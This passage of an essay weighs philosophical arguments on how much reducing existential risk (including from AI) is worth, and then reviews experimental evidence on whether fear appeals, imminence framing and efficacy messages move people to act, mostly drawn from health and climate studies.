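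Without AI, Ord's estimates add up to a risk of about 7% per century. If that risk remained after the transition, humanity could expect about 14 more centuries, compared with about five under a constant risk of one in six. This is still far short of the millions of centuries that advocates have in mind. Rendall accepts that the other risks must also fall permanently. He thinks a benign superintelligence might make that happen, and he puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 to 10%.

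### How likely does the fall have to be?

The philosopher Richard Chappell argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) that Thorstad asks for too much evidence. An action's value is an average across all possibilities, weighted by probability. A 1% chance of extremely high stakes is therefore enough to make the average high, even if the stakes are otherwise low.

How much 1% achieves depends on the numbers. If there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% per century and a 99% chance that it stays at 20%, halving today's risk is worth

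0.01 × 100v + 0.99 × 0.5v ≈ 1.5v

which is three times the value under a constant risk, but hardly astronomical. If the risk might instead fall to one in a million per century, survival would be worth a million centuries, and the same 1% would make halving today's risk worth about 1,000v. Chappell's argument works, but it needs a much deeper and longer-lasting fall than the one in the first example.

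Thorstad replied in December 2025, in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, that the larger the predicted drop in risk, the less likely it is to happen. A time of perils that could support the highest estimates combines four claims: the risk is now 10 to 20%, it will drop within a few centuries, it will drop by a factor of ten thousand or more, and it will stay low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. He sees no reason to give that combination a probability of 1% without a detailed argument, and says it's not obvious that even one in a hundred thousand would be right. He also warns against relying on a 1% chance repeatedly in the same argument, since three independent 1% chances combine to one in a million.

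Thorstad adds that anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, such as one in which a dictator tortures everybody for ages. Chappell answered in the comments that such inventions are much less credible than a time of perils. He also pointed out that Thorstad's original paper called the arguments for a fall in risk only "inconclusive", which is not enough to make the probability of a fall negligible. Chappell seems right about that. Both accept the arithmetic, so their remaining disagreement is about how likely a deep and lasting fall in risk is.

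The fall may not have to be sudden. A reader of Chappell's post, Toby Crisford, first objected that a long future requires absurdly small risks in distant centuries, then withdrew the objection. Suppose the risk is 1/5 this century, 1/6 in the next, 1/7 in the one after and so on, reaching 1% only in the 96th. The chance of surviving all 96 is

4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7 × … × 99/100 = 4%

With a constant 20% risk, it would be about one in two billion. If the risk keeps falling this slowly forever, the expected number of future centuries is infinite. A long, gradual decline in risk can therefore make the stakes very high. But most of the expected value then comes from a small chance of a very long future, and Crisford still had reservations about letting such chances decide what people do. An infinite expected value also has the same problem as Schell's infinite stake.

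Nobody knows what the annual risk is, which Rendall gives as another reason to doubt a constant rate. The British government's Stern Review on climate economics assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. At that rate, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is less than 1 in 22,000. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the annual figure was at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, and almost all of that comes from the lower figure.

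### The risk to people now alive

Advocates can avoid the dispute by talking about the people who would die. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, a 2022 post, the blogger Scott Alexander objected to introducing AI risk through longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority. He cited estimates of a 10% chance of AI that transforms the world by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. On those estimates, AI might kill readers under about 50, along with "everyone you know". He saw no need to persuade them first that people in the year 30,000 matter as much as they do.

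Alexander thought that the two approaches rarely recommend different things in practice. A one in a million chance of preventing the death of everyone on Earth saves about 7,000 lives on average. He estimated that saving that many lives through very effective charities would cost $30 million. He argued that spending $30 million on reducing the danger could probably lower it by more than one in a million, so the work is worth funding even if future generations count for nothing.

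Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make the case with the cost-benefit analysis that governments already use. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics with the 5% chance he gives to full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years:

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

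Spread evenly, that is about 1.85% per decade. Five billion deaths in a population of nine billion would mean that five people in nine die, so each American's risk of dying this way within ten years is about

5/9 × 1.85% ≈ 1%

That is roughly ten times their risk of dying in a car accident.

Cost-benefit analysis then puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death, based on what people will pay for them. Suppose a government values each death prevented at $10 million, and a programme takes 0.1 percentage points off the chance of a global catastrophe this decade. In a country of 340 million people, it prevents on average

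340 million × 5/9 × 0.001 ≈ 189,000

deaths, worth about $1.9 trillion. The government should pay for the programme if it costs less than that, and it can ignore everyone not yet born.

On this argument, a higher risk makes reducing it more valuable, as most people expect. Halving a 2% risk saves ten times as many present lives as halving a 0.2% risk, whatever happens in later centuries. The argument's weak point is its risk estimates, some of which rest on surveys and personal judgement. Nobody can check them against past cases because no catastrophe of this size has happened. Yet even if the estimates were ten times too high, the danger would still be about as great as that of car accidents, which governments spend heavily to prevent.

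Shulman and Thornley also argue that a policy based on the longtermist case would be too demanding. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, governments should impose extreme sacrifices on people today for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would refuse. A cost-benefit policy stops when further safety costs people more than it is worth to them, and Shulman and Thornley think it would still reduce existential risk almost as much as a longtermist policy. It would leave out measures that do little for people now alive, such as refuges to help civilisation recover. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should fund these measures as far as present people are willing to pay for them.

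The philosopher William MacAskill, replying to Alexander, preferred to promote what advocates ultimately care about. People warned only that AI might kill them may also hear that it could make them immortal, and decide that the gamble is worth taking. If progress in AI then slows and the danger no longer looks close, those who joined because of it may leave, and those who raised the alarm may get a bad reputation. Unlike the longtermist argument, the argument from present people relies on imminence, because a catastrophe expected in 200 years would hardly threaten anyone now alive. This gives campaigners a reason to favour early dates.

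### Spend now or save?

Money is the one resource that advocates can easily save for the future. At 5% a year after inflation, a fund grows about 130-fold in a century. The economist Philip Trammell argues that a donor who cares equally about all generations may do more good by investing now and giving later, because most people prefer benefits soon, which raises the return for anyone willing to wait. If there is a 2% chance each year that thieves, governments or unfaithful trustees take the money, the average growth over a century falls to about 17-fold. A one in six chance of extinction in that time would reduce this average by only another sixth.

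Thorstad's model helps show when waiting makes sense. With a constant 20% risk, halving this century's risk is worth 0.5v. Halving next century's risk is worth 0.4v today, because humanity has an 80% chance of surviving until then. These values are so close that a fund that would have 17 times as much to spend next century would probably do better to wait. But if the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each century afterwards, halving it now is worth 100v, while eliminating next century's risk is worth only 0.8v, so no rate of return would justify waiting. If the dangerous century is the next one, the same calculation favours saving.

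The choice therefore depends on whether this is an unusually important time, which Parfit called "the hinge of history". MacAskill has argued since 2019 that it probably isn't the most important. If humanity lasts for a million centuries, a century picked at random has a one in a million chance of being the most influential, so it would take very strong evidence to show that ours is. People today also know much more than their ancestors did about how to affect the future, and their descendants will probably know more still. This argument counts against the claim that the present is unique, but early centuries matter in a way later ones don't because extinction in an early century removes all the later ones. A donor also only has to compare the present with the times when the savings could be spent.

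People cannot save labour for later as they can save money. In a 2014 essay, Ord argued that work on a specific danger is usually more useful shortly before it arrives, when people can see what it looks like. Other work is better done early, such as setting a field's direction, learning skills and recruiting people who will recruit others. Some research also has to proceed in steps, so adding more researchers at the last moment cannot make up for a late start.

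In the discussion under Chappell's post, a reader argued that missing the hinge of history would be worse than wrongly believing in it, so people should act on the possibility even if it is less likely than not. Chappell broadly agreed, but would still keep some money invested in case the hinge comes later.

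## Do messages about near and severe danger move people to act?

Such messages usually slightly change what people think and intend, but there is much less evidence that they change what people do. Most of the experiments concern personal health, where a frightened person can get an injection or stop smoking. The largest experiments on a shared danger are about climate change, and their results depend on whether researchers measured attention, belief, support for policies or effort.

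### The average fear appeal

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat to make people act against it. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether such messages persuade people or make them stop listening. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group received a frightening message and another received a milder one, a neutral one or none at all. The experimenters then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

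The average effect was d = 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. The letter d stands for the difference between the two groups, measured against how much people vary anyway:

d = (average with the fear appeal − average without it) / standard deviation

If attitudes on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.29 is a gain of about 6 points. Around 61% of the people who saw the frightening message would then score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if the message did nothing. For a yes-or-no choice, the conversion that Tannenbaum and colleagues used gives an odds ratio of

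e^(1.81 × 0.29) ≈ 1.7

A message with that effect would raise the share of people who get vaccinated from 10% to about 16%, or from 50% to about 63%. That would be a worthwhile gain from a leaflet, though it would not change what most people do.

The average combines attitudes, intentions and behaviour. About four-fifths of the samples answered on the day they saw the message, so we can learn little from it about whether the effect lasts. In the 71 samples where experimenters measured fear, the messages raised it by d = 1.00, more than three times their average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

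Results varied widely, and some messages did worse than no message. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, recommended behaviour or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired on average.

### Which features helped

Many warnings stress how terrible a danger is. Tannenbaum and colleagues separated this severity from susceptibility, or how likely the danger is to strike the person who hears the message. In one experiment they included, researchers told some women that one in fourteen women develops breast cancer, and told others the same thing but added, "You also run that risk!"

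| What the message emphasised | Samples | Average effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity and susceptibility | 78 | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 |
| Susceptibility only | 20 | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 |
| Severity only | 125 | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 |
| Neither | 17 | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.27 |

The intervals overlap, so the ranking is only suggestive, but the results for behaviour are similar. Messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility changed what people did, while the effect of messages that stressed severity alone could have been zero. Adding detail about how bad a catastrophe would be may therefore help a campaign less than showing people that it could affect them.

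Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that raising fear beyond a moderate level makes a message neither more nor less effective. Only 21 samples allowed a proper comparison of moderate with high fear, and the average difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. That interval is wide enough to include a modest gain or a modest loss, so the conclusion is less secure than the overall average.

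Fear appeals worked about twice as well when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), as when they recommended an ongoing one, such as exercising (0.21). They also worked somewhat better on audiences with more women, and when they said that the recommended action works or that people can do it. These comparisons are between different experiments, which may also have differed in other ways.

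### Personal and shared dangers

At least 202 of the 248 samples concerned health, and only 13 dealt with the environment or society. The average effect in those 13 was 0.24, close to the overall figure, but the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.45. The true effect for shared dangers could therefore be as large as the effect for health, or close to zero.

There are good reasons to expect warnings about shared dangers to work differently from health warnings. A smoker who quits protects their own lungs, but someone who campaigns for an arms treaty gives up free time, shares any benefit with everyone who didn't campaign, and hardly changes the chance that governments will sign. People can often act on a health message by going to a single appointment, whereas campaigns against shared dangers usually need years of repeated effort, which fear appeals are less effective at producing. Opinions about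 climate policy also tend to follow party loyalties, while few people see a tetanus injection as part of their political identity.

Extinction would affect everyone, so a speaker doesn't need to prove that the listener belongs to a high-risk group. But people may find it harder to feel personally at risk from a danger everyone shares. The health experiments can't settle whether they do. Those experiments also relied heavily on young people, with university students making up 145 of the samples.

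### "By 2046" or "within 20 years"

A speaker can make a danger seem nearer by describing the same date differently. This is an equivalence frame, which changes the wording but not the facts. *Temporal Frames of Environmental Threats* (Tetik and Faro, 2025) compared headlines that give a calendar year with headlines that give the time left, and found that 93% of the online climate change news articles it analysed used a date. The "12 years" slogan was an exception, since newspapers could have written "by 2030" instead.

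The full study appeared in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026. King's College London's *Is that the time?* (2026) illustrates the difference with water shortages "by 2046" and "within 20 years". The earlier conference paper gives the designs and numbers of several of the experiments:

| Message | Measure | Date | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon rainforest becomes savannah (by 2064 / in 41 years) | How long the wait feels, from 1 (very short) to 7 | 2.46 | 2.17 |
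| Andean bears face extinction (by 2063 / within 40 years) | The same | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| Andean bears keep a healthy population (by 2063 / within 40 years) | The same | 4.31 | 4.23 |
| Drought displaces 700 million people (by 2030 / in 7 years) | Share of users who clicked | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Andean bears go extinct (by 2062 / the same time in years) | Share who chose the bears' charity | 41% | 54% |

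The third row shows that the wording made no clear difference when the news was good. Earlier research had found the opposite effect for money that people expect to receive, and Tetik and Faro reproduced it. They asked 201 people to imagine either receiving $3,500 or having to pay it. Most of those who imagined receiving the money said that "in 5 months" felt longer than "in October 2023", while most of those who imagined paying it said that "in 5 months" felt shorter. Tetik and Faro favour the explanation that naming the time left makes people feel they are counting down towards the threat.

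In a field test of the drought message, a news app sent one of the two versions to each of 23,035 users, who did not know they were in an experiment. In London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change*, Faro describes the result as 25% greater engagement, and the rounded percentages in the table imply slightly more. That amounts to about six extra clicks per thousand notifications, and more than 97% of the people who received the better wording did not click.

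Clicking on a story about drought takes a second, is free and may reflect only curiosity, so it does not show that readers would act against drought. The donation experiment comes closer to measuring action, but participants were directing the researchers' money rather than giving their own. They chose which of two charities, one for bears and one for sea turtles, would receive $100 if their name was drawn. The time-left wording moved support from turtles to bears, which does not show that it would increase total donations. This shift may still be useful to a campaign that competes with other good causes, though the advantage could disappear if every campaign adopted the same wording.

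*When a Day Means More than a Year* (Chandran and Menon, 2004) reports a related effect in three studies of health risks. People who read that a hazard strikes "every day" thought it was closer and more concrete than people who read that it strikes "every year". They were also more worried and more inclined to take precautions. The daily wording can describe air pollution or smoking, which kill people every day, but not a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that has never happened.

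### When the danger really is nearer

Tetik and Faro changed only the wording and kept the date the same, so their experiment doesn't show whether people respond to imminence itself. Testing that would require telling some participants that the harm will come sooner.

In *Fear Arousal, Efficacy, and Imminency*, Godwin Chu (1966) tested how 1,204 schoolchildren responded to a talk about roundworms. Eighteen groups heard different versions of the talk, and two more groups served as controls. Chu varied how severe, likely and imminent the talk made the harm sound, and how effective it made a drug sound. More children wanted to take the drug when the talk described a worse or more likely harm. On imminence, Chu concluded only that the effects needed further study.

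Chu's study, one of the few direct tests of nearness, gave no clear answer, and it concerned a parasite that a child could get rid of with medicine. The effect of extra fear also varied widely in Chu's data. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the strongest talk with the middle one in three groups of children, each told something different about how well the drug worked. The strongest talk did much better in one group (d = 1.06), slightly worse in another (−0.18) and somewhat better in the third (0.36).

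The milder talks in Chu's study persuaded fewer children, but their effects held up better when the children later heard opposing arguments. Campaigners rarely test for this. Warnings about climate change or AI attract organised replies, so a message that persuades more people in a single sitting may do less well over a whole campaign.

### Psychological distance

Researchers have studied imminence less than the broader idea of psychological distance, which is the feeling that something is far away in time or place, happens to people unlike oneself, or may not happen at all. A flood expected next week in another country is near in time but can still feel remote.

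Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested ways of reducing this distance in the largest experiment on climate messages discussed here. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Everyone then answered questions about their belief in climate change and support for nine policies, such as carbon taxes and better public transport, and said whether they would share on social media a tip about eating less meat and dairy. They could then do a dull task that paid for real trees.

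People in the distance group read about two recent disasters in their own region, ticked the parts of their lives that climate change affects, and learned that the correct answer was all of them. They then wrote about what the consequences would mean for their family and community, imagining them "happening today". The exercise raised belief in climate change by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, more than any other message. The gain was small partly because average belief was already about 86.

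The distance exercise combined time, place and personal involvement, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from nearness in time. Another result suggests that nearness in time may not be the main factor. The exercise that raised policy support most, by 2.6 points, asked people to write a letter to a child they knew, who would read it as an adult in about 2055. In it, they described what they had done to leave the child a healthy planet. The exercise directed people's attention three decades ahead but connected that future to someone they cared about. Campaigners may therefore be able to make a distant danger feel close without presenting it as happening sooner.

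### The gloomy message

Another group in the same experiment read a deliberately frightening text with pictures. It said that people who worry about polar bears and rising seas are "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible", and that other threats are much closer and much more catastrophic. Because the text presented these threats as both severe and near, its results can't be attributed to severity alone.

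The gloomy text raised willingness to share the tip by 12.1 percentage points over the control group. This was by far the largest positive effect on any of the four outcomes, and it appeared even among people who generally doubted climate change. However, this result reflects what people said they would do, and Vlasceanu and colleagues excluded those who did not use social media, about a third of the sample.

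The same text reduced support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate, up to about 65 on the scale. They were a minority of the sample, but they are the people a campaign still has to persuade. Someone who judges a campaign by how widely its posts are shared would see a success and could miss the loss of support among undecided people.

An experiment led by Alyssa Sinclair found a different result on sharing. According to the Center for Media at Risk's *How Climate News Framing Impacts Readers* (2026), people read real climate headlines and opening sentences, either as published or rewritten to stress crisis or opportunity. The opportunity versions appear to have left readers in a better mood, more willing to read and share the articles, and better able to remember them. The results may conflict because Sinclair's readers decided whether to share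 the article itself, while people in the 63-country experiment could share a practical tip after reading something grim.

### Why the tree result is hard to interpret

People who read the gloomy text, did the distance exercise or wrote the letter also planted fewer trees than the control group. Fear may have made people give up, but the design of the experiment also allows a more mundane explanation.

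Participants could have up to eight trees planted, one for each page of 60 numbers they completed. On each page, they had to mark the numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and they could stop whenever they liked. The task came after the questions about belief, policies and sharing, in a survey that people expected to take about 15 minutes.

The control group had to spend only ten seconds on its passage from Dickens. The gloomy group rated its emotions before and after reading the text and looking at the pictures. The distance and letter groups had to write several sentences. People in these groups reached the tree task later, and had less time left for it if they had set aside a fixed amount. The messages that reduced tree planting were the ones that took longest.

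Vlasceanu and colleagues then adjusted the results statistically for the time people had spent. Some of the harmful effects remained, and five of the other messages now appeared to increase tree planting. One of the five was a statement that 99% of climate scientists agree that the planet is warming, mainly because of human activity. But the adjustment is imperfect because people chose how long to take, and a patient person may both read slowly and be more willing to search eight pages of numbers. A control text as long as the gloomy one would have given a cleaner comparison.

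Vlasceanu and colleagues consider two other explanations. A vivid account of the danger may make planting a few trees seem pointless, or people may feel they have done their part by agreeing to share a post. The second seems less likely, because in every group the people willing to share also planted more trees, but it can't be ruled out, since committed people may do more of everything. The gloomy message failed to increase effort, but the experiment doesn't show that gloom discourages it.

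### "Climate emergency"

Many campaigners and editors have tried to convey urgency by changing a single word. *The Guardian* began using "climate emergency" and "climate crisis" for this reason in 2019, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's *If you want Americans to pay attention to climate change*.

In *Upping the ante?*, Feldman and Hart (2021) compared the newer terms "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" with "climate change". According to Grist, they showed more than 2,300 people invented news posts, of the kind people skim on Twitter, that used one of the three terms. The posts described threats such as wildfires, what people were doing in response, or both. The choice of term had no effect on fear, hope, support for policies, intended political action or the belief that people can deal with the problem together. Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) reports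 that "emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and less newsworthy.

A 2020 study in Taiwan had found that "climate crisis" backfired among conservatives, but Feldman and Hart did not find this in their sample. Their experiment measured only the effect of briefly seeing a few posts, so it can't show whether years of hearing the word "emergency" gradually build support or wear people out.

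Audiences at talks by the behavioural scientist Wändi Bruine de Bruin kept asking whether "crisis" or "emergency" would work better, according to Canada's National Observer (2024), so she and her colleagues surveyed Americans about several terms. Nieman Lab's *If you want Americans to pay attention to climate change* (2024) reports that people knew more about "climate change" and "global warming", and were more concerned about them, than about "climate crisis", "climate emergency" or "climate justice". Familiarity may explain much of the difference, since people are unlikely to worry much about a phrase they barely recognise. If so, the newer terms could catch up as people get used to them. For now, these findings give campaigners no reason to expect much from the stronger terms.

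### From attention to action

Urgent messages draw attention more easily than they do anything else. Stating how much time is left attracts a few more readers, and a frightening text can make many more people willing to share something. Changing beliefs is harder, at least on climate change, where most people in the 63 countries studied were already convinced and the most effective message raised belief by about two points.

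The effect of urgent messages on policy support depends on the audience and the kind of urgency. Gloomy messages lowered support among doubters, and the word "emergency" had no effect. Kohl and Stenhouse tested an explicit deadline in an experiment described in UCF's *Deadlines may be effective in building support for climate change action*. Some people read an article that gave a deadline for avoiding catastrophe, others read one that rejected the idea of a deadline, and a control group read neither. Only the deadline article raised support for political action above the control group's level. Kohl thought this counted against the worry that deadlines make people give up, and it does. But a difference from the control group does not prove that the deadline article worked better than the one rejecting deadlines.

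Even in health research, the evidence is weakest for actions that take effort. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages made people look for information, talk about vaccines, view them more favourably and intend to get them. The effects were larger on attention and attitudes than on intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference between tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal.

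A tetanus experiment suggests that warnings may also need to include a specific plan for acting. Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965), in *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, found that fear improved people's attitudes to the tetanus injection and strengthened their intention to get it. But people who received a specific plan for getting the injection were significantly more likely to go. More fear made no difference to whether they went, although some was necessary. A plan for preventing a disease can be an address and a time, but campaigners against nuclear war or dangerous AI have to work out an equivalent.

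Researchers are also poor at predicting which messages will lead to action. In a forecasting study linked to the 63-country experiment, academics and members of the public predicted how the messages would affect Americans. The academics were more accurate than the public on belief and policy support, but on tree planting neither group beat simple rules such as assuming that no message would have any effect.

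## Does showing that the danger can be prevented help?

The psychologist Howard Leventhal, whose tetanus experiment showed that frightened people also need a plan, thought that a frightening message can lead people to control either the danger or their fear. Someone afraid of skin cancer can put on sunscreen or stop thinking about the disease. Either may ease the fear, but only sunscreen lowers the risk. Telling people that a remedy works usually makes them more likely to use it, at least in health campaigns. There is much less evidence that a warning without a remedy does harm.

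### Witte's model

Kim Witte, an American communication researcher, developed Leventhal's idea into the extended parallel process model. She introduced it in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why some frightening messages persuade people while others fail or have the opposite effect. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes the process in steps.

People first judge how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message. In 1988 the American government announced that 80 million households should test their homes for radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. The tests were cheap and simple, but the public hardly responded, because people did not think radon was very dangerous or that their own homes had much of it.

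If the threat seems serious, people become afraid and ask whether they can do anything about it. They need to believe that the remedy works (response efficacy) and that they can carry it out (self-efficacy). If the message doesn't mention a remedy, they rely on past experience and what they already believe.

In Witte's model, the perceived threat determines how strongly people react, and their efficacy beliefs determine what they do. People who think they can avert the danger try to do so, while those who think they can't try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them.

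The switch happens at what Witte calls the critical point, where the perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. People who are fully confident in the remedy never reach it, so a greater threat only makes them more willing to act, while people with no confidence reach it at once. Moderately confident people respond to a growing threat for a while and then give up. If the model is right, a campaign that goes from warning of a million deaths to warning of extinction, while still asking people to sign the same petition, could lose supporters. Campaigners can't tell where the critical point lies without finding out what their audience already believes.

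Witte also applied the model to large technological hazards. She classed nuclear fallout, reactor accidents and radioactive waste as dangers that people dread but feel unable to control, so she expected people to control their fear rather than the danger. People living next to a reactor, for example, might deny that it could have an accident, ignore the risk, or protest angrily. Protest is an odd example of controlling fear, because it can get a reactor closed. It is also often what campaigners against a shared danger want from their audience, so the model fits best where people can protect themselves individually.

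Even so, people facing a shared danger seem to want to hear about remedies. After the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, European governments tried to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll near two French nuclear power stations in which 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, another 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened, and 43% wanted to know about preventing accidents and about the effects of radiation.

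### Does fear backfire without a remedy?

Witte's model can support the strong claim that frightening people without offering a remedy makes them less likely to act than if they had heard nothing. It can also support the weaker claim that such a warning works less well than one that offers a remedy.

In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) accepted only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did, and just six qualified. Adding threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and adding efficacy changed it only when threat was high (d = 0.71). They concluded that campaigners should use threatening messages only if pilot studies show that the campaign raises efficacy.

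A threat that has no effect has not backfired, so these results support the weak claim. But they also leave room for the strong one. People who got both threat and efficacy did 0.31 better than those who got efficacy alone, and 0.71 better than those who got threat alone. If we can subtract one average from the other, efficacy alone beat threat alone by

0.71 − 0.31 = 0.40

So either the threat message alone did some harm or the efficacy message alone did some good, compared with receiving neither. Six experiments are too few to tell which.

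In a second paper, *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018), Kok, Peters, Ruiter and two colleagues went further, arguing that fear changes behaviour only under "specific, rare circumstances" and that sound research did not support positive effects of fear appeals. White and Albarracín replied that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. Albarracín had co-written the large meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, which found no type of fear appeal that reliably backfired.

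The two camps disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both agreed that frightening messages do little, at best, for people who doubt they can act, and that campaigners should try to raise those people's confidence. They differed mainly over which evidence to accept. Peters and his colleagues apply strict rules that leave very few experiments, while Albarracín's approach includes many more by counting intentions as well as behaviour and by comparing one experiment with another.

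Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, took the second approach. They combined 158 comparisons, covering 19,736 people, between a frightening message and a milder one or none. They then sorted the messages by what each one told people about the remedy:

| What the message told people | Comparisons | Average effect on intentions and behaviour (d) | 95% confidence interval |
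|---|---|---|---|
| The remedy works | 81 | 0.35 | 0.33 to 0.37 |
| Nothing about whether it works | 60 | 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.27 |
| The remedy may not work | 17 | 0.23 | 0.19 to 0.28 |
| You can do it | 44 | 0.29 | 0.24 to 0.33 |
| Nothing about whether you can do it | 104 | 0.31 | 0.29 to 0.34 |
| It is hard to do | 10 | 0.09 | −0.05 to 0.23 |

The first three rows sort the messages by response efficacy, and the last three sort the same messages by self-efficacy. Messages that said the remedy works had roughly twice the effect of those that didn't, but the latter still had a positive effect on average. Even messages that cast doubt on the remedy, such as one warning that people can catch HIV while using a condom, did not backfire. Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that researchers may have made their frightening messages more persuasive than the milder ones in other ways too, which would inflate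 the effects in every row.

Telling people that they could carry out the remedy had no measurable additional effect. This result is less certain, because only one of the 84 papers and manuscripts varied that information on its own. It may also be due to the type of remedy, since most people already know how to get an injection.

A cleaner test compares frightening messages with and without efficacy information in the same experiment. Bigsby and Albarracín found 19 such comparisons, in which efficacy information raised intentions and behaviour by d = 0.79, more than twice the average effect of the fear appeals themselves. However, some of the comparison messages cast doubt on the remedy, so the figure probably exaggerates what a campaign would gain by adding a remedy to a warning.

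The results for environmental dangers are much less encouraging. Across 11 comparisons, frightening messages had an average effect of only 0.06 on intentions and behaviour. Frantz et al. (2024) tested climate messages and found that people's beliefs about the threat and their own efficacy were hard to shift. Even when those beliefs became stronger, people did not reliably intend to do more.

### What people can do together

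One person can do very little about a shared danger, so a campaign has to convince people that a group can succeed. Psychologists call this belief collective efficacy. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested it along with many other approaches on 31,324 people in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of 17 short exercises about climate change or to a control group that watched a five-minute video about tying knots. The video took about as long as the exercises, unlike the control text in the 63-country experiment.

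Participants could then take several kinds of action. Public advocacy included signing up for a newsletter and promising to attend a climate march. Political advocacy included signing a petition and writing a letter to a representative, which the researchers delivered. Financial advocacy meant donating money the researchers provided and promising to move savings out of banks that finance fossil fuels.

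One of the most effective exercises combined collective efficacy with the emotional benefits of taking action. It described successful campaigns, such as those of the Sunrise Movement, a group of young American climate activists that it credited with helping to get climate measures into a 2022 law. It also told people that taking action could make them happier and connect them with others, and asked them to write about such experiences. The exercise raised public advocacy by 10 points on a 100-point scale (d = 0.30) and political advocacy by 6 points (d = 0.16). In follow-up studies, efficacy and positive emotion worked better together than either did alone.

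Another exercise combined threat, injustice and efficacy. People were told that rising seas, stronger hurricanes, droughts and heat waves would harm everyone, and that children, the elderly and the poor would suffer most although they had done least to cause the problem. They were then asked whether action would make the world fairer. Goldwert and colleagues call this exercise "comparatively less effective" and conclude that efficacy works better when combined with positive emotions than with negative ones.

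That conclusion may be right, but the experiment doesn't test it cleanly because the exercises differed in much more than emotional tone. For example, hearing that a campaign has already changed a law gives people better evidence that action works than being asked whether action would be fair. Some gloomier exercises were also effective. One taught people how climate change raises their household costs, asked them to describe how it might disrupt their lives, and told them that the larger victories depend on acting together. It increased advocacy and did more than any other exercise to increase promises to fly less and eat less beef.

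An appeal to purity did about as well as the collective efficacy exercise. Its urgent message was that pollution was tainting America's sacred natural monuments and that people had to fight it "before it is too late". The appeal raised financial advocacy by 6 points, more than any other exercise, and also raised it among Republicans, on whom most of the exercises had little effect. A cheerful message about the jobs, cleaner air and cheaper energy that climate action would bring had no detectable effect on any kind of advocacy.

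The ranking also changed when Goldwert and colleagues looked only at the two things people actually did, donating and writing letters. The appeal to purity increased donations most. A message that presented climate action as patriotic increased letter-writing most, multiplying the odds of writing one by 1.27. That would raise the share of people who wrote a letter from 41%, the control group's rate, to about 47%.

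The gains may not have lasted. Two weeks later, Goldwert and colleagues found no differences between the control group and any other group. Only a quarter of the participants answered the second survey, too few to detect small effects, so we don't know whether the gains disappeared or went undetected.

### Doomism

Campaigners who stress how near and severe a danger is may worry about encouraging doomism, the belief that catastrophe is now inevitable and action pointless. The American climate scientist Michael Mann wrote in 2021 that doomism "arguably poses a greater threat to climate action than outright denial", because both give people a reason to do nothing. Dupuy made a similar complaint about the French writers who predict the collapse of industrial civilisation.

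*Navigating the climate change minefield* (2024), by researchers at the University of British Columbia, describes doomism as more common in the United States than scepticism about climate change. It relies on surveys from 2018 and 2019. In one, more people thought that humans cannot address global warming than denied that it is happening. In another, more people opposed climate action for doomist reasons than out of scepticism.

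These surveys are several years old, and the first does not quite measure doomism. Someone may think that humans cannot address global warming because they believe its causes are natural, or because they expect countries not to cooperate, and still not expect a catastrophe. The control group's behaviour in the experiment by Goldwert and colleagues doesn't suggest that the public has given up either. After watching only a video about knots, 49% donated to an environmental organisation and 65% said they would attend a climate march. Promising to march takes little effort and the donated money was not their own, but people who thought action was pointless would have little reason to promise or donate.

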